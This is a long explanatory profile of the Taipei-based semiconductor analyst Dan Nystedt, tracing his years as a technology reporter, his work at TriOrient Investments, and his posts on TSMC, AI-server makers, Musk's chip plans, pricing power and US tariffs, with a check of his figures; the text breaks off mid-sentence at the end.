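# Dan Nystedt: technology journalist and semiconductor commentator in Taipei

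## Who is Dan Nystedt, and how did he move from reporting to investment research?

Dan Nystedt is a technology analyst in Taiwan who writes in English about the companies that make chips and AI servers, the data-centre computers built around AI chips. He is vice president of research at TriOrient Investments, a private investment firm, and was previously a journalist. Most readers outside Taiwan know him from X, where he posts as @dnystedt, mainly about Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), AI chips and the politics around both.

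People who follow AI hardware read him largely because he lives in Taiwan and reads Chinese. Much of the supply chain for AI computers runs through Taiwan, and much of the news about it appears first in Chinese. *Taiwan-Based Analyst Dan Nystedt Talks East-West Tech Tensions*, the trade site insideHPC's introduction to a November 2025 podcast interview, describes him as a former journalist who lives in Taiwan and is fluent in Chinese, and recommends him as "a source of important market and technology signals". Hosts tend to praise their guests, so this is weak evidence that he is accurate, but it gives a fair idea of what his audience wants from him. The hosts asked about rivalries in chip manufacturing and AI, the complexity of the supply chain, China's dominance in rare earths, and how the tension between China and the West looks from Taiwan.

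### TSMC and the terms of the trade

Euromoney's *Taiwan's electronic revolution* describes four main stages in making a chip. Engineers design the circuits. A factory, called a fab, etches them onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that carries many chips at once. Packaging firms cut the wafer apart and fit each chip with a casing and connecting pins, and testers check the result. Companies such as Intel long did all of this themselves, but TSMC, which started in 1987, built its business on making chips that other companies had designed. Such a company is called a foundry, and TSMC is now the largest. It sells no chips under its own name, so customers can give it their designs without helping a competitor. According to TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025, it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers that year.

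A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres (3nm, 2nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation that fits more transistors into the same space. TSMC's 3nm chips brought in 24% of its wafer revenue in 2025.

AI chip designers depend on TSMC because most of them own no fabs. Nvidia, the leading designer, was a young graphics chip company when it began working with TSMC around 1998, according to the Computer History Museum's *Taiwan Rising*. IMD, a Swiss business school, traces Nvidia's $4 trillion valuation in July 2025 to work TSMC's engineers had done long before. That account is a little embellished, but Nvidia does depend on TSMC. Engineers fit a chip design to one foundry's process, so moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work. The number of advanced AI chips that reach the market each year therefore depends heavily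 on how many wafers TSMC can produce, at which node, and for whom.

AI now drives much of TSMC's business. Its revenue rose 35.9% in dollar terms in 2025, when the company reported strong AI demand all year and only a mild recovery outside AI. News about Taiwan matters to the chip industry because nine of the fourteen fabs TSMC lists are there, including all four of the very large ones it calls GIGAFABs. The others are in China, Japan and the United States.

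### Reporting from Taipei

Nystedt came to this subject as a news reporter. The Canadian trade publication IT World Canada keeps an archive of his stories, *Articles by Dan Nystedt*. The earliest one that can be dated covers an eight-day visit to Taiwan by Richard Stallman, the American programmer who founded the free software movement, to lobby the island's PC makers. *RMS visits ASUS* (23 July 2005), a blog post by a free-software developer, discusses Stallman's unhappy visit to the computer maker ASUS. This was presumably on the same trip, which would put Nystedt's story no later than July 2005. He may well have worked elsewhere before then.

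He was probably writing for a news agency rather than for Canadians in particular. The American magazine InfoWorld also ran the Stallman story, and the archive shows Canadian editors converting the prices in someone else's copy. One summary at IT World Canada gives the cost of a Skype calling plan as $34.63, with US$29.95 in brackets. The agency was very likely the IDG News Service, which the American publisher International Data Group ran to supply its technology titles, including InfoWorld.

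As an agency reporter in 2005 and 2006, Nystedt covered a wide range of stories. He wrote about seven men whom South Korean police arrested on suspicion of stealing flash memory technology from the chipmaker Hynix. The police believed the men planned to use it in their own factory in China. He also covered Taiwanese support for AMD's Turion notebook processor and Intel's new flash chips for mobile phones. Later in 2005, he reported on a Taiwanese court that ordered executives of a file-sharing company to pay fines and serve up to three years in jail. He also wrote about the end of the "Intel Inside" slogan and about hackers in Malaysia who failed to break into a security program. Early in 2006, IT World Canada published his story on Google's plan for a Chinese search service that would block results Beijing considered sensitive.

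TSMC hardly appears in Nystedt's stories from these years. The chip companies in his headlines are mostly makers of memory and processors, such as Samsung, Hynix, Intel and AMD. But in some stories he was already doing what an investment analyst does, taking a piece of news and working out who would pay for it. When China loosened its currency's peg to the dollar in July 2005, the renminbi rose about 2%, from 8.28 to 8.11 per dollar. Nystedt wrote about the effect on PC prices and concluded that they would not change. Soon afterwards he reported analysts' view that computer buyers had little to fear from the rising cost of memory chips and LCD screens. Late in 2006 IT World Canada carried a report that Quanta, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, would finish the first US$100 laptops for schoolchildren in poor countries by the end of the year and start mass production early in 2007. The source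 was Quanta itself, not the charity behind the laptops.

### How he sourced three stories

The Stallman piece, IT World Canada's *GNU guru asks Taiwan PC makers to free their drivers*, draws on a speech at National Taiwan University in Taipei and on Stallman's answers to questions. Drivers are small programs that let an operating system control hardware, and Stallman wanted manufacturers to provide enough information for volunteers to write their own. Nystedt noted that two Taiwanese graphics-chip makers, Via and XGI, had released some driver code the month before. Stallman took no credit for that and had not yet looked at the code. Nystedt also reported that Stallman declined to name the companies he had met or to guess whether the trip would achieve anything. The story does not include a reply from any PC maker.

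The article's opening sentence has changed. Linux Today's *GNU Guru Asks Taiwan PC Makers to Free Their Drivers* quotes a version in which Stallman wants the companies "to release source code for their drivers". In the version now at IT World Canada, he wants the specifications that developers need to write free drivers. The difference matters to free software advocates because a company can publish specifications and still keep its code private. The second version is correct, since Stallman asks only for "the information about what their drivers have to do" when he is quoted a sentence later. Either Nystedt or an editor got the demand slightly wrong at first, and one of them fixed it.

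Nystedt wrote the second story from documents. On 30 November 2005 Samsung pleaded guilty in San Francisco to joining a worldwide conspiracy to fix the price of DRAM, the working memory in personal computers, and agreed to pay $300 million. The Star's *Samsung pleads guilty in chip pricefixing scheme* (2005), datelined San Francisco, names the judge and describes the ruling. Nystedt's version at IT World Canada leaves out the court proceedings and draws on a prepared statement by a Samsung marketing director and on the US Justice Department. He added the earlier fines of $185 million for Hynix and $160 million for the German maker Infineon, and the investigation's total so far of $646 million.

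He ended by questioning the US government's claim that the conspirators had hurt computer makers by keeping prices high. He noted that in 2001, the year in question, most DRAM makers lost heavily and sold at or below cost for much of the time. That is worth reporting, but it is limited evidence against the claim, because companies that fix prices in a slump can still lose money. They lose less than they would have, and their customers pay the difference. Nystedt kept covering the case. By mid-2006, IT World Canada had published his report that California and 33 other states planned to sue seven DRAM makers. Federal fines had by then reached $731 million.

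The third story is the closest to his present work. On 7 December 2006 the Japanese memory maker Elpida and Taiwan's Powerchip announced a joint venture to build four DRAM fabs in Taiwan. Nystedt's report for IT World Canada draws on the heads of both companies, Yukio Sakamoto of Elpida and Frank Huang of Powerchip, and it is full of the quantities that an investor would want:

- The partners planned to invest US$13.9 billion over five years and to split both the cost and the output evenly.
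- Each fab would process 60,000 wafers a month, for a total of 240,000.
- The first fab would start mass production in August 2007, on a 70-nanometre process.
- Powerchip expected to hire 8,000 people by the time the fourth fab was ready.

For scale, 240,000 wafers a month is about 2.9 million a year, or roughly a sixth of the capacity that TSMC reported for 2025.

Outlets reported different sums for the joint venture. Reuters' *Elpida, Powerchip bet up to $15.5 bln on chip JV* (2006) gave the top of a range, while Nystedt gave a single, lower figure. The archive summary at IT World Canada has $16 billion, apparently in Canadian dollars, since US$13.9 billion comes to about that much at the exchange rate from the Skype story.

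Nystedt explained the terms as he went (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre; a wafer yields thousands of DRAM chips). He thought the industry was ready for new factories because most memory makers had put their recent money into flash, DRAM prices had jumped, and Microsoft's new Windows Vista would need more memory than its predecessor. Sakamoto conceded to him that China offered better incentives, but said the company had chosen Taiwan because of the infrastructure there and the relationship with Powerchip. Nystedt also reported Sakamoto's promise to overtake Samsung in DRAM within three years, but did not include an outside analyst's view of how likely that was.

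Nystedt used no anonymous sources in any of the three. He started from a public remark or written statement, named the person or organization behind it, and added figures and background. Like much agency news written to a deadline, they rely mostly on what the company or campaigner says.

### TriOrient Investments

Nystedt was still filing stories in the winter of 2006–07. He left journalism and joined TriOrient at some point between then and November 2025, but the exact dates are not established. insideHPC gives his title and calls him a former journalist but doesn't say when he changed jobs.

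Julia Bergström interviewed TriOrient's president in *Meet Chris Cottorone of TriOrient Investments*, for the magazine of the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan. Bergström and insideHPC both describe the firm as a private institutional investor active in Asian markets since 2010. Cottorone more specifically called it a single-family office that a friend of his had launched "in 2010 or 2011".

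A single-family office is a company that manages the wealth of one family. It may employ analysts and buy shares, bonds or property much as a fund would, but it doesn't raise money from the public, so it has no outside clients. Cottorone told Bergström that TriOrient puts preserving capital ahead of making large profits, prefers stable, low-risk investments in Taiwan, and in many ways works more like an asset manager than a private equity fund. He did not say what TriOrient owns. He also said that Taiwan has no clear regulations defining family offices, which makes it hard to count them.

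The office grew out of an investment research firm that the same friend had founded earlier and that Cottorone joined in 2008. The firm's staff started at three in the morning and had market reports ready by seven for banks such as Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan. Their work included translating company announcements. When the friend set up the family office, Cottorone kept running the research team in the early hours and spent the rest of the day visiting companies the office might invest in, with the team's analysis in hand.

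Cottorone did not mention Nystedt in the interview, so it is unknown how Nystedt divides his time between research for the family and research for banks. A former agency reporter who reads Chinese would be useful to a firm like this. Finding the important figure in a Taiwanese company's announcement and explaining it in plain English before the market opens is close to the work he was doing for a different customer in 2006.

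He also uses this skill in his posts on X, which draw mainly on company filings and the Taiwanese press. He publishes them under his own name, not the firm's. The firm invests a family's money in the market he writes about, so readers might reasonably call him an independent commentator only in the sense that he works for neither a chipmaker nor a newspaper.

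## What does he post about TSMC and the chip supply chain, and where does he get it?

Nystedt's posts on X are press summaries, company results, running totals he adds up himself, and threads of quotations from executives. His posts from April 2026 take the same forms as those from 2025, but the sums of money are larger and Elon Musk's plan to build a chip factory has become a recurring subject.

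Many of his posts also circulate outside X. AI Gossip (2025), an account on the investing app Longport, copies them with the credit "Source: Dan Nystedt". His posts usually end with stock tickers, and one about server makers in Taiwan may list those of Nvidia, Dell, Amazon and Microsoft. Presumably he expects many of his readers to own American shares.

### Press summaries

In June 2025 Nystedt posted that TSMC's plant in Arizona had produced its first chips for Apple, AMD and Nvidia. He linked to the Commercial Times, a Chinese-language business daily in Taiwan. This is a typical press summary, a post in which he passes on in English what a news outlet has reported. He chose the newspaper's story and condensed it to a few lines for people who would never have seen the original.

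He labels these posts "media report", often without naming the outlet. On 19 April 2026, in a post that AI Gossip (2026) copied, he wrote that Samsung would hold a ceremony five days later to move equipment into its fab in Taylor, Texas. He said Samsung was preparing to make Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips there under a $16.5 billion contract.

A press summary from ten days earlier, about rivals courting TSMC's engineers and suppliers, is harder to verify. AI Gossip copied it too. According to the post, Musk had already hired TSMC engineers for packaging and circuit-board work in Texas and was now hiring more for his chip factory. The post also says Samsung, Intel, Japan's Rapidus and two Chinese foundries were paying extra for equipment and materials from TSMC-certified suppliers and cutting their own testing time. It doesn't give the number of engineers, and a reader can't tell whether the information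 came from a company, a recruiter or gossip. The copy has no link either, though Nystedt may have put one in the original thread.

### TSMC's results

His threads on TSMC's quarterly results are more reliable, because the company publishes the figures. Each quarter, TSMC also forecasts the next quarter's revenue, gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) and operating margin (the share left after research and overheads as well). Nystedt puts the results next to the forecast, so readers can see whether TSMC beat it.

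Nystedt's January 2025 thread on TSMC's results for the last quarter of 2024 matches the company's release (TSMC, 2025) except on net income. Both give revenue of NT$868.46 billion, a gross margin of 59.0% and an operating margin of 49.0%. Nystedt put net income at NT$374.47 billion and the release has NT$374.68 billion, a difference of less than 0.1%. He probably used the figure that includes the minority partners' share of TSMC's joint ventures, while the release gives only the share that belongs to TSMC's own shareholders.

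Nystedt sometimes calculates TSMC's quarterly revenue before the company announces it. Taiwan requires listed companies to publish their revenue every month, so he can add up the three monthly figures. On 10 April 2026 he did this for the first quarter and got NT$1.134 trillion (US$35.9 billion), just above the top of the company's forecast. AI Gossip preserves his caveat that TSMC had not announced the figure and that it came from the monthly reports. Six days later TSMC (2026) reported NT$1,134.10 billion. He also gave the previous record as NT$1.05 trillion, from the last quarter of 2025, which matches the NT$1,046.09 billion in TSMC's release for that quarter.

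When the full results arrived on 16 April, he posted a thread in the usual format, now with the word "BEAT" in capitals after the two margins and the net profit. AI Gossip's copy has these lines:

- Revenue of US$35.9 billion, up 35.1% on the year.
- Gross margin of 66.2%, against a forecast of 63–65%.
- Operating margin of 58.1%, against a forecast of 54–56%.
- Net profit of US$18.1 billion, against an expected $17 billion.

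The revenue line mixes two currencies. TSMC's sales rose 35.1% in Taiwan dollars but 40.6% in US dollars, because the Taiwan dollar had strengthened over the year. A reader who takes the line at face value will think TSMC's US dollar sales grew more slowly than they did. The mistake is easy to make because both figures are correct and appear close together in the release.

TSMC forecasts revenue and margins but not profit, so the "expected" net profit of $17 billion must be someone else's estimate, most likely an average of analysts' forecasts. Nystedt didn't name the source. His thread labels both profit and margins "BEAT", though only the margins were compared with TSMC's own forecast.

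### Adding up the "Big 6"

Many of the AI chips TSMC makes go into servers assembled by Taiwanese contract manufacturers. Nystedt follows six of these companies, which he calls the "Big 6": Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec and Gigabyte. They also publish their revenue monthly, while the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, report only once a quarter. The monthly figures therefore give an early sign of how much the hyperscalers are spending on AI.

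Nystedt calculates the combined total himself. His figure for August 2025 was NT$1.11 trillion, up 24.8% from a year earlier, and for September it was NT$1.399 trillion, up 26.9%. In November the total for the six was NT$1.50 trillion, up 45.4%, which he called their best month ever. AI Gossip copied his August and November posts.

The September total can be broken down by company. Taiwan News gives Foxconn's revenue for the month, and Nystedt had posted figures from press reports for four of the other companies on 9 October. Subtracting these five figures from the total gives Gigabyte's revenue.

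| Company | September 2025 revenue (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Foxconn | 837.0 |
| Wistron | 203.4 |
| Quanta | 184.1 |
| Wiwynn | 86.3 |
| Inventec | 60.6 |
| Gigabyte (remainder) | 27.6 |
| Nystedt's total | 1,399.0 |

The remainder is a plausible monthly figure for Gigabyte, the smallest of the six, so the addition seems correct, but only if Nystedt counted both Wistron and Wiwynn in full. If he had left Wiwynn out, Gigabyte's figure would have to be about NT$114 billion, nearly twice Inventec's.

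Wistron founded Wiwynn and still controls it. A parent company's consolidated revenue includes its subsidiaries' sales to outsiders, and t.media's *Taiwan's AI Server Makers Shatter Q1 Records* (2026) describes Wistron's revenue as consolidated while listing Wiwynn separately. Nystedt's total therefore almost certainly counts Wiwynn's sales twice. Counting them once lowers the September total to about NT$1.31 trillion, 6% less than he posted.

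The double counting also inflates the growth rate, because Wiwynn has been growing faster than the group. Wiwynn's November revenue rose 159% to NT$96.9 billion, according to figures that Nystedt posted on 9 December and AI Gossip copied. Subtracting the duplicate Wiwynn revenue from both years' November totals lowers the Big 6's growth from 45.4% to about 41%.

Foxconn distorts the series more. It accounts for 60% of the September total and assembles most of the world's iPhones. Taiwan News reports that Foxconn's revenue from AI servers, cloud and networking products overtook its revenue from consumer devices only in the second quarter of 2025, and that category covers more than AI servers. If the category made up 40% of Foxconn's September sales, about NT$500 billion of the Big 6 total, more than a third, came from phones, computers and components.

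Apple's iPhone release schedule probably affects the monthly changes as well. Foxconn's revenue rose 38% from August to September, which accounts for about four fifths of the rise in Nystedt's total between those months. Taiwan News attributes the increase to demand for AI servers, but Apple also releases its new iPhones in September.

Over a full year, though, Foxconn holds the growth rate down. Its September revenue rose 14.2%, while that of the other five, with Wiwynn still counted twice, rose about 52%. Double-counting Wiwynn inflates the headline growth of 26.9% and Foxconn lowers it, so it would match the real growth in AI servers only by coincidence. Quanta and Inventec make the figure even less reliable as a measure of AI servers, since both still make a lot of notebooks.

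The individual companies' figures are more useful than the total. Quanta's revenue for March 2026 was NT$362.8 billion, almost double its September figure, and Wistron's was NT$333.0 billion, up from NT$203.4 billion. Nystedt posted both figures on 9 April in a press summary that AI Gossip copied, and t.media gave the same quarterly figures for Wistron, Quanta and Wiwynn the next day. Nystedt and t.media both attributed the growth to servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips. In his December post, Nystedt also credited servers built around Google's and Amazon's own chips, so the boom in Taiwan doesn't reflect Nvidia's sales alone.

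### Elon Musk's 100 billion chips

Some of Nystedt's threads consist of quotations from an executive. In October and November 2025 he posted several of Musk's remarks about the chips that Tesla designs for its cars and robots. The October news was mostly about AI5, Tesla's next chip. Musk confirmed that Samsung in Texas and TSMC in Arizona would both make it, and that Tesla would order more than its cars needed and use the surplus in robots and data centres, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Taps Samsung and TSMC U.S. Fabs for AI5*.

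In November, Musk told the investor Ron Baron that the foundries were too slow. They had said a new fab would take five years to reach production, and Musk wanted one or two. Nystedt quoted Musk as saying it would be great if they could supply "100 billion, 200 billion AI chips a year" in the time Tesla needed them. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants foundry partners to build* quotes Musk giving the same range, so Nystedt's quotation is correct.

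Musk's figure of 100 billion to 200 billion chips a year is unrealistic. If each wafer yields 400 chips, 100 billion chips would take 250 million wafers a year. That is about 19 times the 12.91 million wafers that TSMC, the world's largest foundry, shipped in 2024, and 200 billion chips would take twice as many. TSMC shipped 15.023 million wafers in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but even the lower figure would take nearly 17 times that. Tom's Hardware also points out that the 2025 total includes wafers made on old processes that would be no use for AI chips.

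The figure of 400 chips per wafer is generous. Particle.news describes AI5 as a half-reticle design. The reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, is about 26 by 33 millimetres, so half of it is roughly 430 square millimetres. About 130 chips of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, before subtracting defective ones. At that rate, 100 billion chips would take some 770 million wafers, about 51 times as many as TSMC shipped in 2025.

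Musk's own factory would also fall far short. TechSpot's *Elon Musk says Tesla could build a gigantic chip fab* reports a plan for 100,000 wafers a month at first and eventually a million. At a million a month, the factory would make 12 million wafers a year, or 4.8 billion chips on the generous assumption. That is less than a twentieth of the lower figure Musk gave Baron.

Tom's Hardware wondered whether Musk meant dollars. Nvidia had sold four million Hopper chips for about $100 billion over roughly two years, and TSMC and Samsung could plausibly soon make $100–200 billion worth of AI processors a year. If Musk did mean dollars, though, it is hard to see why he was complaining about TSMC and Samsung.

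Musk may have said chips in November when he meant watts. In March 2026 he announced the factory, by then called Terafab, and Fortune (2026) reported a target of enough chips for 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing a year on Earth, with a terawatt in space. A hundred gigawatts is 100 billion watts. Musk has suggested that AI5 might use as little as 250 watts, in which case 100–200 gigawatts would require 400–800 million chips a year. At 130 chips per wafer, that would take three to six million wafers, or 20–40% of TSMC's 2025 shipments.

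Nystedt did have doubts about the plan. In *Faced With "Infinite" Delays From TSMC & Samsung*, an article on the Baron interview, Muhammad Zuhair of the hardware site Wccftech reported Nystedt's argument that a fab would take up a huge share of Tesla's capital spending and that, even with the money, Musk would lack the skilled people and the leading-edge chip technology. These are good objections to building a fab, but they would apply just as well if Tesla needed a thousandth as many chips. Nystedt doesn't question the 100–200 billion figure in Zuhair's account. The wafer arithmetic would have been at least as useful to a reader judging whether Musk was serious.

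The cost objection has held up well. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Terafab could cost $5 trillion. In its article on the estimate, Tom's Hardware assumes Terafab would need 25.1 million logic wafers a year. That would take at least 105 fabs at around $30 billion each, excluding memory factories. The talent shortage may be easier to fix if Nystedt's April summary about Musk hiring TSMC's engineers is right.

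TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, played down the risk from Terafab at the company's shareholder meeting on 4 June 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC chair says CoPoS could scale within years while downplaying risk from Terafab* for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. Wei said TSMC's long-term advantage still lay in its technology, its manufacturing efficiency and its customers' trust. But he agreed with Musk that there was a shortage, and admitted that it would be "a long time before we can meet customer demand", as Morales (2026) reported for Tom's Hardware.

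## What does he argue about chip prices, tariffs and export controls?

Wei could admit to a shortage in June 2026 with little fear of losing business, because his customers had no other supplier to turn to. A year earlier, Nystedt had told an interviewer that chipmakers were gaining bargaining power over their customers. He has also argued against President Trump's claims about Taiwan and his tariffs, and has guessed at the motive behind one American export control.

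### Hyperscalers and pricing power

In spring 2025 Nystedt told an investment newsletter that the chip industry was "getting pricing power" because "the customer has changed". Chips used to go mostly into PCs, phones and televisions, he said, so they had to be as cheap as possible. The big customers now are hyperscalers, which have far more money. UncoverAlpha's *TSMC* quotes the three growth rates he had worked out in support:

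- 17% a year from 1966 to 1996, when he says the customers were the military and the space program.
- 4.8% a year from 1996 to 2016, when they were consumers.
- 8.1% a year from 2016 to 2024, as the hyperscalers took over.

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which collects chipmakers' sales figures, puts the industry's sales at about $132 billion in 1996 and $339 billion in 2016. That is a compound annual growth rate of (339 ÷ 132)^(1/20) − 1, or 4.8%, as he said. His later figure is also correct, though it depends a good deal on the end year he chose.

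| Period | Sales ($ billion) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2016 | 132 to 339 | 4.8% |
| 2016–2023 | 339 to 527 | 6.5% |
| 2016–2024 | 339 to 630 | 8.1% |
| 2016–2025 | 339 to 792 | 9.9% |

Much of the acceleration he described came from 2024 alone, when sales rose by about a fifth. Sales did even better in 2025, so figures that end in 2024 now make his case look weaker than it is.

Nystedt called the thirty years from 1966 to 1996 "the previous 20 years", probably by a slip of the tongue. Growth of 17% a year over that period multiplies sales by 111, which would put 1966 sales at about $1.2 billion. That is plausible, since American output alone was around $1 billion a year in the mid-1960s.

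His explanation for the 17% is much weaker than his arithmetic. Military and space buyers dominated the industry before 1966 and only briefly afterwards. The economist John Tilton, in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), put the US government's share of American integrated circuits at 100% in 1962, 53% in 1966 and 37% in 1968. Calculators, and then PCs, drove much of the growth over the following decades. So for a good part of Nystedt's fast period, much of the growth came from the same kind of customer he blames for the slow period.

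The government's money didn't keep prices up either. By Tilton's figures, the average price of an integrated circuit fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968. Sales grew because volumes rose faster than prices fell, not because chipmakers could charge more.

The industry's small starting point also explains much of the slowdown. If sales had kept growing at 17% after 1996, they would have reached about $3 trillion in 2016, or 4% of the world's economic output, so growth had to slow whoever was buying. Inflation also makes the early growth look faster than it was. After subtracting the rise in US consumer prices, the three rates are roughly 11%, 2.6% and 4.5%.

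Sales growth is a poor measure of pricing power because it mixes price with volume. Revenue per wafer is a better one. TSMC's dollar revenue rose 35.9% in 2025 while its wafer shipments rose 16%, so it earned about 17% more per wafer. Some of that increase came from a shift to newer nodes, which cost more to make, rather than from higher prices for the same product. But TSMC's gross margin also rose, from 59.0% at the end of 2024 to 66.2% in early 2026, so higher costs did not cancel out the increase. Full factories also raise margins, so the margin gain can't all be attributed to pricing power.

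Events since the interview have mostly supported his view. When he gave it, Apple, which sells to consumers, was still TSMC's largest customer, and Nvidia was second. *TSMC, the ‘Fed of AI’, Eyes Memory* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that Nvidia was the largest by November 2026. TSMC's finance chief had forecast revenue growth of close to 20% a year for five years. Revenue grew 35.9% in 2025, and in October 2026 *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that it was on course to grow 44% that year. That would bring revenue to nearly double its 2024 level.

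It is harder to say whether the change of customer is the cause. Chen's supply-chain sources noticed TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly, and they attributed that power to its technological lead and its scale. Nystedt gave UncoverAlpha another explanation, saying that it costs a designer $800 million to adapt a 2nm design to another company's fab. A customer facing that cost will accept a price rise whether it sells phones or cloud computing. Hyperscalers are also few and very large, which normally gives buyers more bargaining power.

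Memory chips are a useful comparison because several companies make them and customers can switch suppliers more easily. Their prices still soared in 2026, which The Information blamed on a shortage driven by AI hardware. Apple raised the prices of its own devices, citing the cost of memory. This fits Nystedt's account well, since wealthy buyers bid up the price of a part that consumers also need. But memory prices also jumped in 2006, when he was reporting on them and the customers were PC makers. A shortage gives sellers pricing power while it lasts. His argument holds only if they keep that power afterward, and nobody can test that until supply catches up.

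### Did Taiwan steal the American chip industry?

In October 2024 Trump, then a candidate, said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Taiwan had "stolen" America's chip industry. He had made similar accusations before and also suggested that Taiwan should pay the United States for its defence, according to Invezz's *Did Taiwan really 'steal' the US chip industry as Trump claims?* (2024). Nystedt responded in a thread that month that Taiwan had not stolen the industry, and he pointed to America's chip designers as evidence.

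Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom are American companies that pay TSMC to make the chips they sell under their own names. American companies earn more than half of the world's chip revenue, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, which credits part of that success to the division of labour with Taiwan. A start-up like Nvidia could not have afforded a fab in the 1990s, but it could enter the business by having a foundry make its chips.

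The history doesn't look like theft either, because American companies began moving the work abroad themselves. Fairchild, one of the first Silicon Valley chipmakers, opened a plant in Hong Kong around 1963 to assemble and test its chips, because attaching wires by hand was too expensive at American wages, according to Stratechery's *American Disruption*. That was more than twenty years before TSMC existed. Taiwan started making chips under a licence from the American company RCA, which trained Taiwanese engineers in the 1970s.

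Intel's failure to become a foundry was also largely its own doing. A former TSMC employee told UncoverAlpha that Intel made prospective customers use its own design tools, and that the customers' engineers spent months learning them and then asked for the standard tools. TSMC had built its process around the standard tools. DW, the German broadcaster, notes that Trump offered no evidence for his accusation.

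The United States has still lost much of its share of chipmaking, even though nobody stole it. It had about 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and makes about 12% of the world's chips now. Its position is worse in the most advanced chips. TSMC makes more than 90% of them, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Needs Reassurances on Semiconductor Reshoring* (2025), and most of its fabs are in Taiwan, which China has vowed to take, by force if necessary. If China blockaded the island, Nvidia would have nothing to sell, so its current share of world chip revenue would do little to help the United States.

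The lost production is also hard to get back. Chip companies learn to raise yields, the share of usable chips on each wafer, by making chips in quantity, with suppliers and experienced engineers close by. Domino Theory's *Trump Is Trying to Force a Revival of Chip Manufacturing*, a spring 2025 article for which Nystedt was interviewed, gives an industry estimate that a fab costs 30% more to build and run in the United States than in Taiwan. Other estimates in the article put the cost of American production 150% to 250% higher. In an opinion piece, the historian Chris Miller (2025) wrote that the United States also has hardly any of the later steps, assembly and packaging, which companies moved to Asia from the 1960s onwards.

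Nystedt accepts much of this. He explained to Domino Theory why TSMC couldn't start a new process in Taiwan and Arizona at the same time. Teaching engineers to put a new chip into mass production takes time. In Taiwan they can travel between fabs by high-speed rail in a couple of hours, while flying them to Arizona would delay chips that customers want as soon as possible. He thought faster transfers might be possible "down the road".

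He also saw America's near-total reliance on TSMC as a weakness. When there was talk of TSMC taking over Intel's fabs, he objected that this would only make TSMC bigger, and that a robust industry needs several manufacturers. He thought Intel needed cash, and time to win customers' trust, more than it needed TSMC's technology. He suggested that TSMC, perhaps with chip designers such as Nvidia, should invest in Intel's foundry business, which might also help TSMC in any future antitrust case. Nvidia agreed that September to invest $5 billion in Intel, though without TSMC and in the whole company rather than just its foundry business.

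Nystedt is right about the word "stolen", and the designers' success shows that America did very well out of the arrangement. But that success doesn't address the worry about a blockade, which he takes more seriously in his remarks about Intel.

### Tariffs and TSMC's American fabs

Trump threatened heavy tariffs on Taiwanese chips early in 2025. In a thread that February, Nystedt argued that tariffs are almost always the wrong tool for semiconductors. The timing was unlucky for his argument, because on 3 March Wei joined Trump at the White House to announce another $100 billion for Arizona, which brought TSMC's American commitment to $165 billion.

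Trump took credit for TSMC's investment in the United States. PC Gamer's *Trump gave global chipmaking leader TSMC an offer it could not refuse* reports his account, in which he told the company to build in America or pay a tax of perhaps 25%, perhaps 100%. Taiwan News gives him some support, attributing the growth of TSMC's commitment from an original $12 billion largely to pressure from Washington. The best evidence comes from Japan, and it suggests that TSMC was not only following demand. TSMC delayed its second plant there partly because it was moving money to the United States faster, ahead of possible tariffs, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in ARPU's *Trump's Tariff Gun*.

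But the threat can't explain the whole $165 billion. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and ITIF's *Trump's Proposed Tariffs on Taiwanese Semiconductors Would Backfire* noted in January 2025 that the company already planned to spend $65 billion on three. The Biden administration had encouraged that plan with $6.6 billion in subsidies. The threat could explain at most the other $100 billion, and TSMC had other reasons to expand near its American customers while AI demand was growing so fast. Pledging money is also easier than building a fab. Rhodium Group's *Trump Has A Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It* argues that companies will follow through only if the economics make sense, and that tariffs could spoil them.

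TSMC made much the same argument to the US government. In a letter to the Commerce Department, it asked for a tariff exemption so that work in Arizona could go ahead quickly, according to a report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. TSMC had an interest in not paying, but its argument is sound, because a tariff on chips from Taiwan takes money from the company that is supposed to be building in Arizona, or from its American customers. UncoverAlpha expected the customers to bear most of the tariff, since they had no other supplier.

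In July 2026 TSMC raised its pledged U.S. investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits a U.S.-Taiwan trade and investment deal announced in January. The department is praising its own work, but TSMC also pledged $100 billion in 2025 after tariff threats, so the timing of the two pledges is probably not a coincidence.

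This counts against Nystedt only if threatening a tariff is the same as imposing one. The threat probably did bring some investment forward, but the US government has been careful not to apply the tariff that followed to most of the important chips.

That tariff, which dates from January 2026, is a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced logic chips and the machines and parts that contain them. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, lists seven exceptions based on how the buyer will use the product. The costliest is for American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculated that this exception let $143.2 billion worth of processing units enter the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. The full 25% duty on those imports would have been nearly $36 billion.

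The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was supposed to deliver a review of it by 1 July 2026 but had published nothing by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include several hyperscalers, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Its members would pay much of the tariff, so the estimate is not neutral, but $90 billion is the right order of magnitude given Hsiao's import figures. On 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration was drafting a "targeted" chip tariff, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Companies that produce in the United States would not pay it, but companies that don't build there should expect to.

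Taiwan faces two other American duties that touch chips only lightly:

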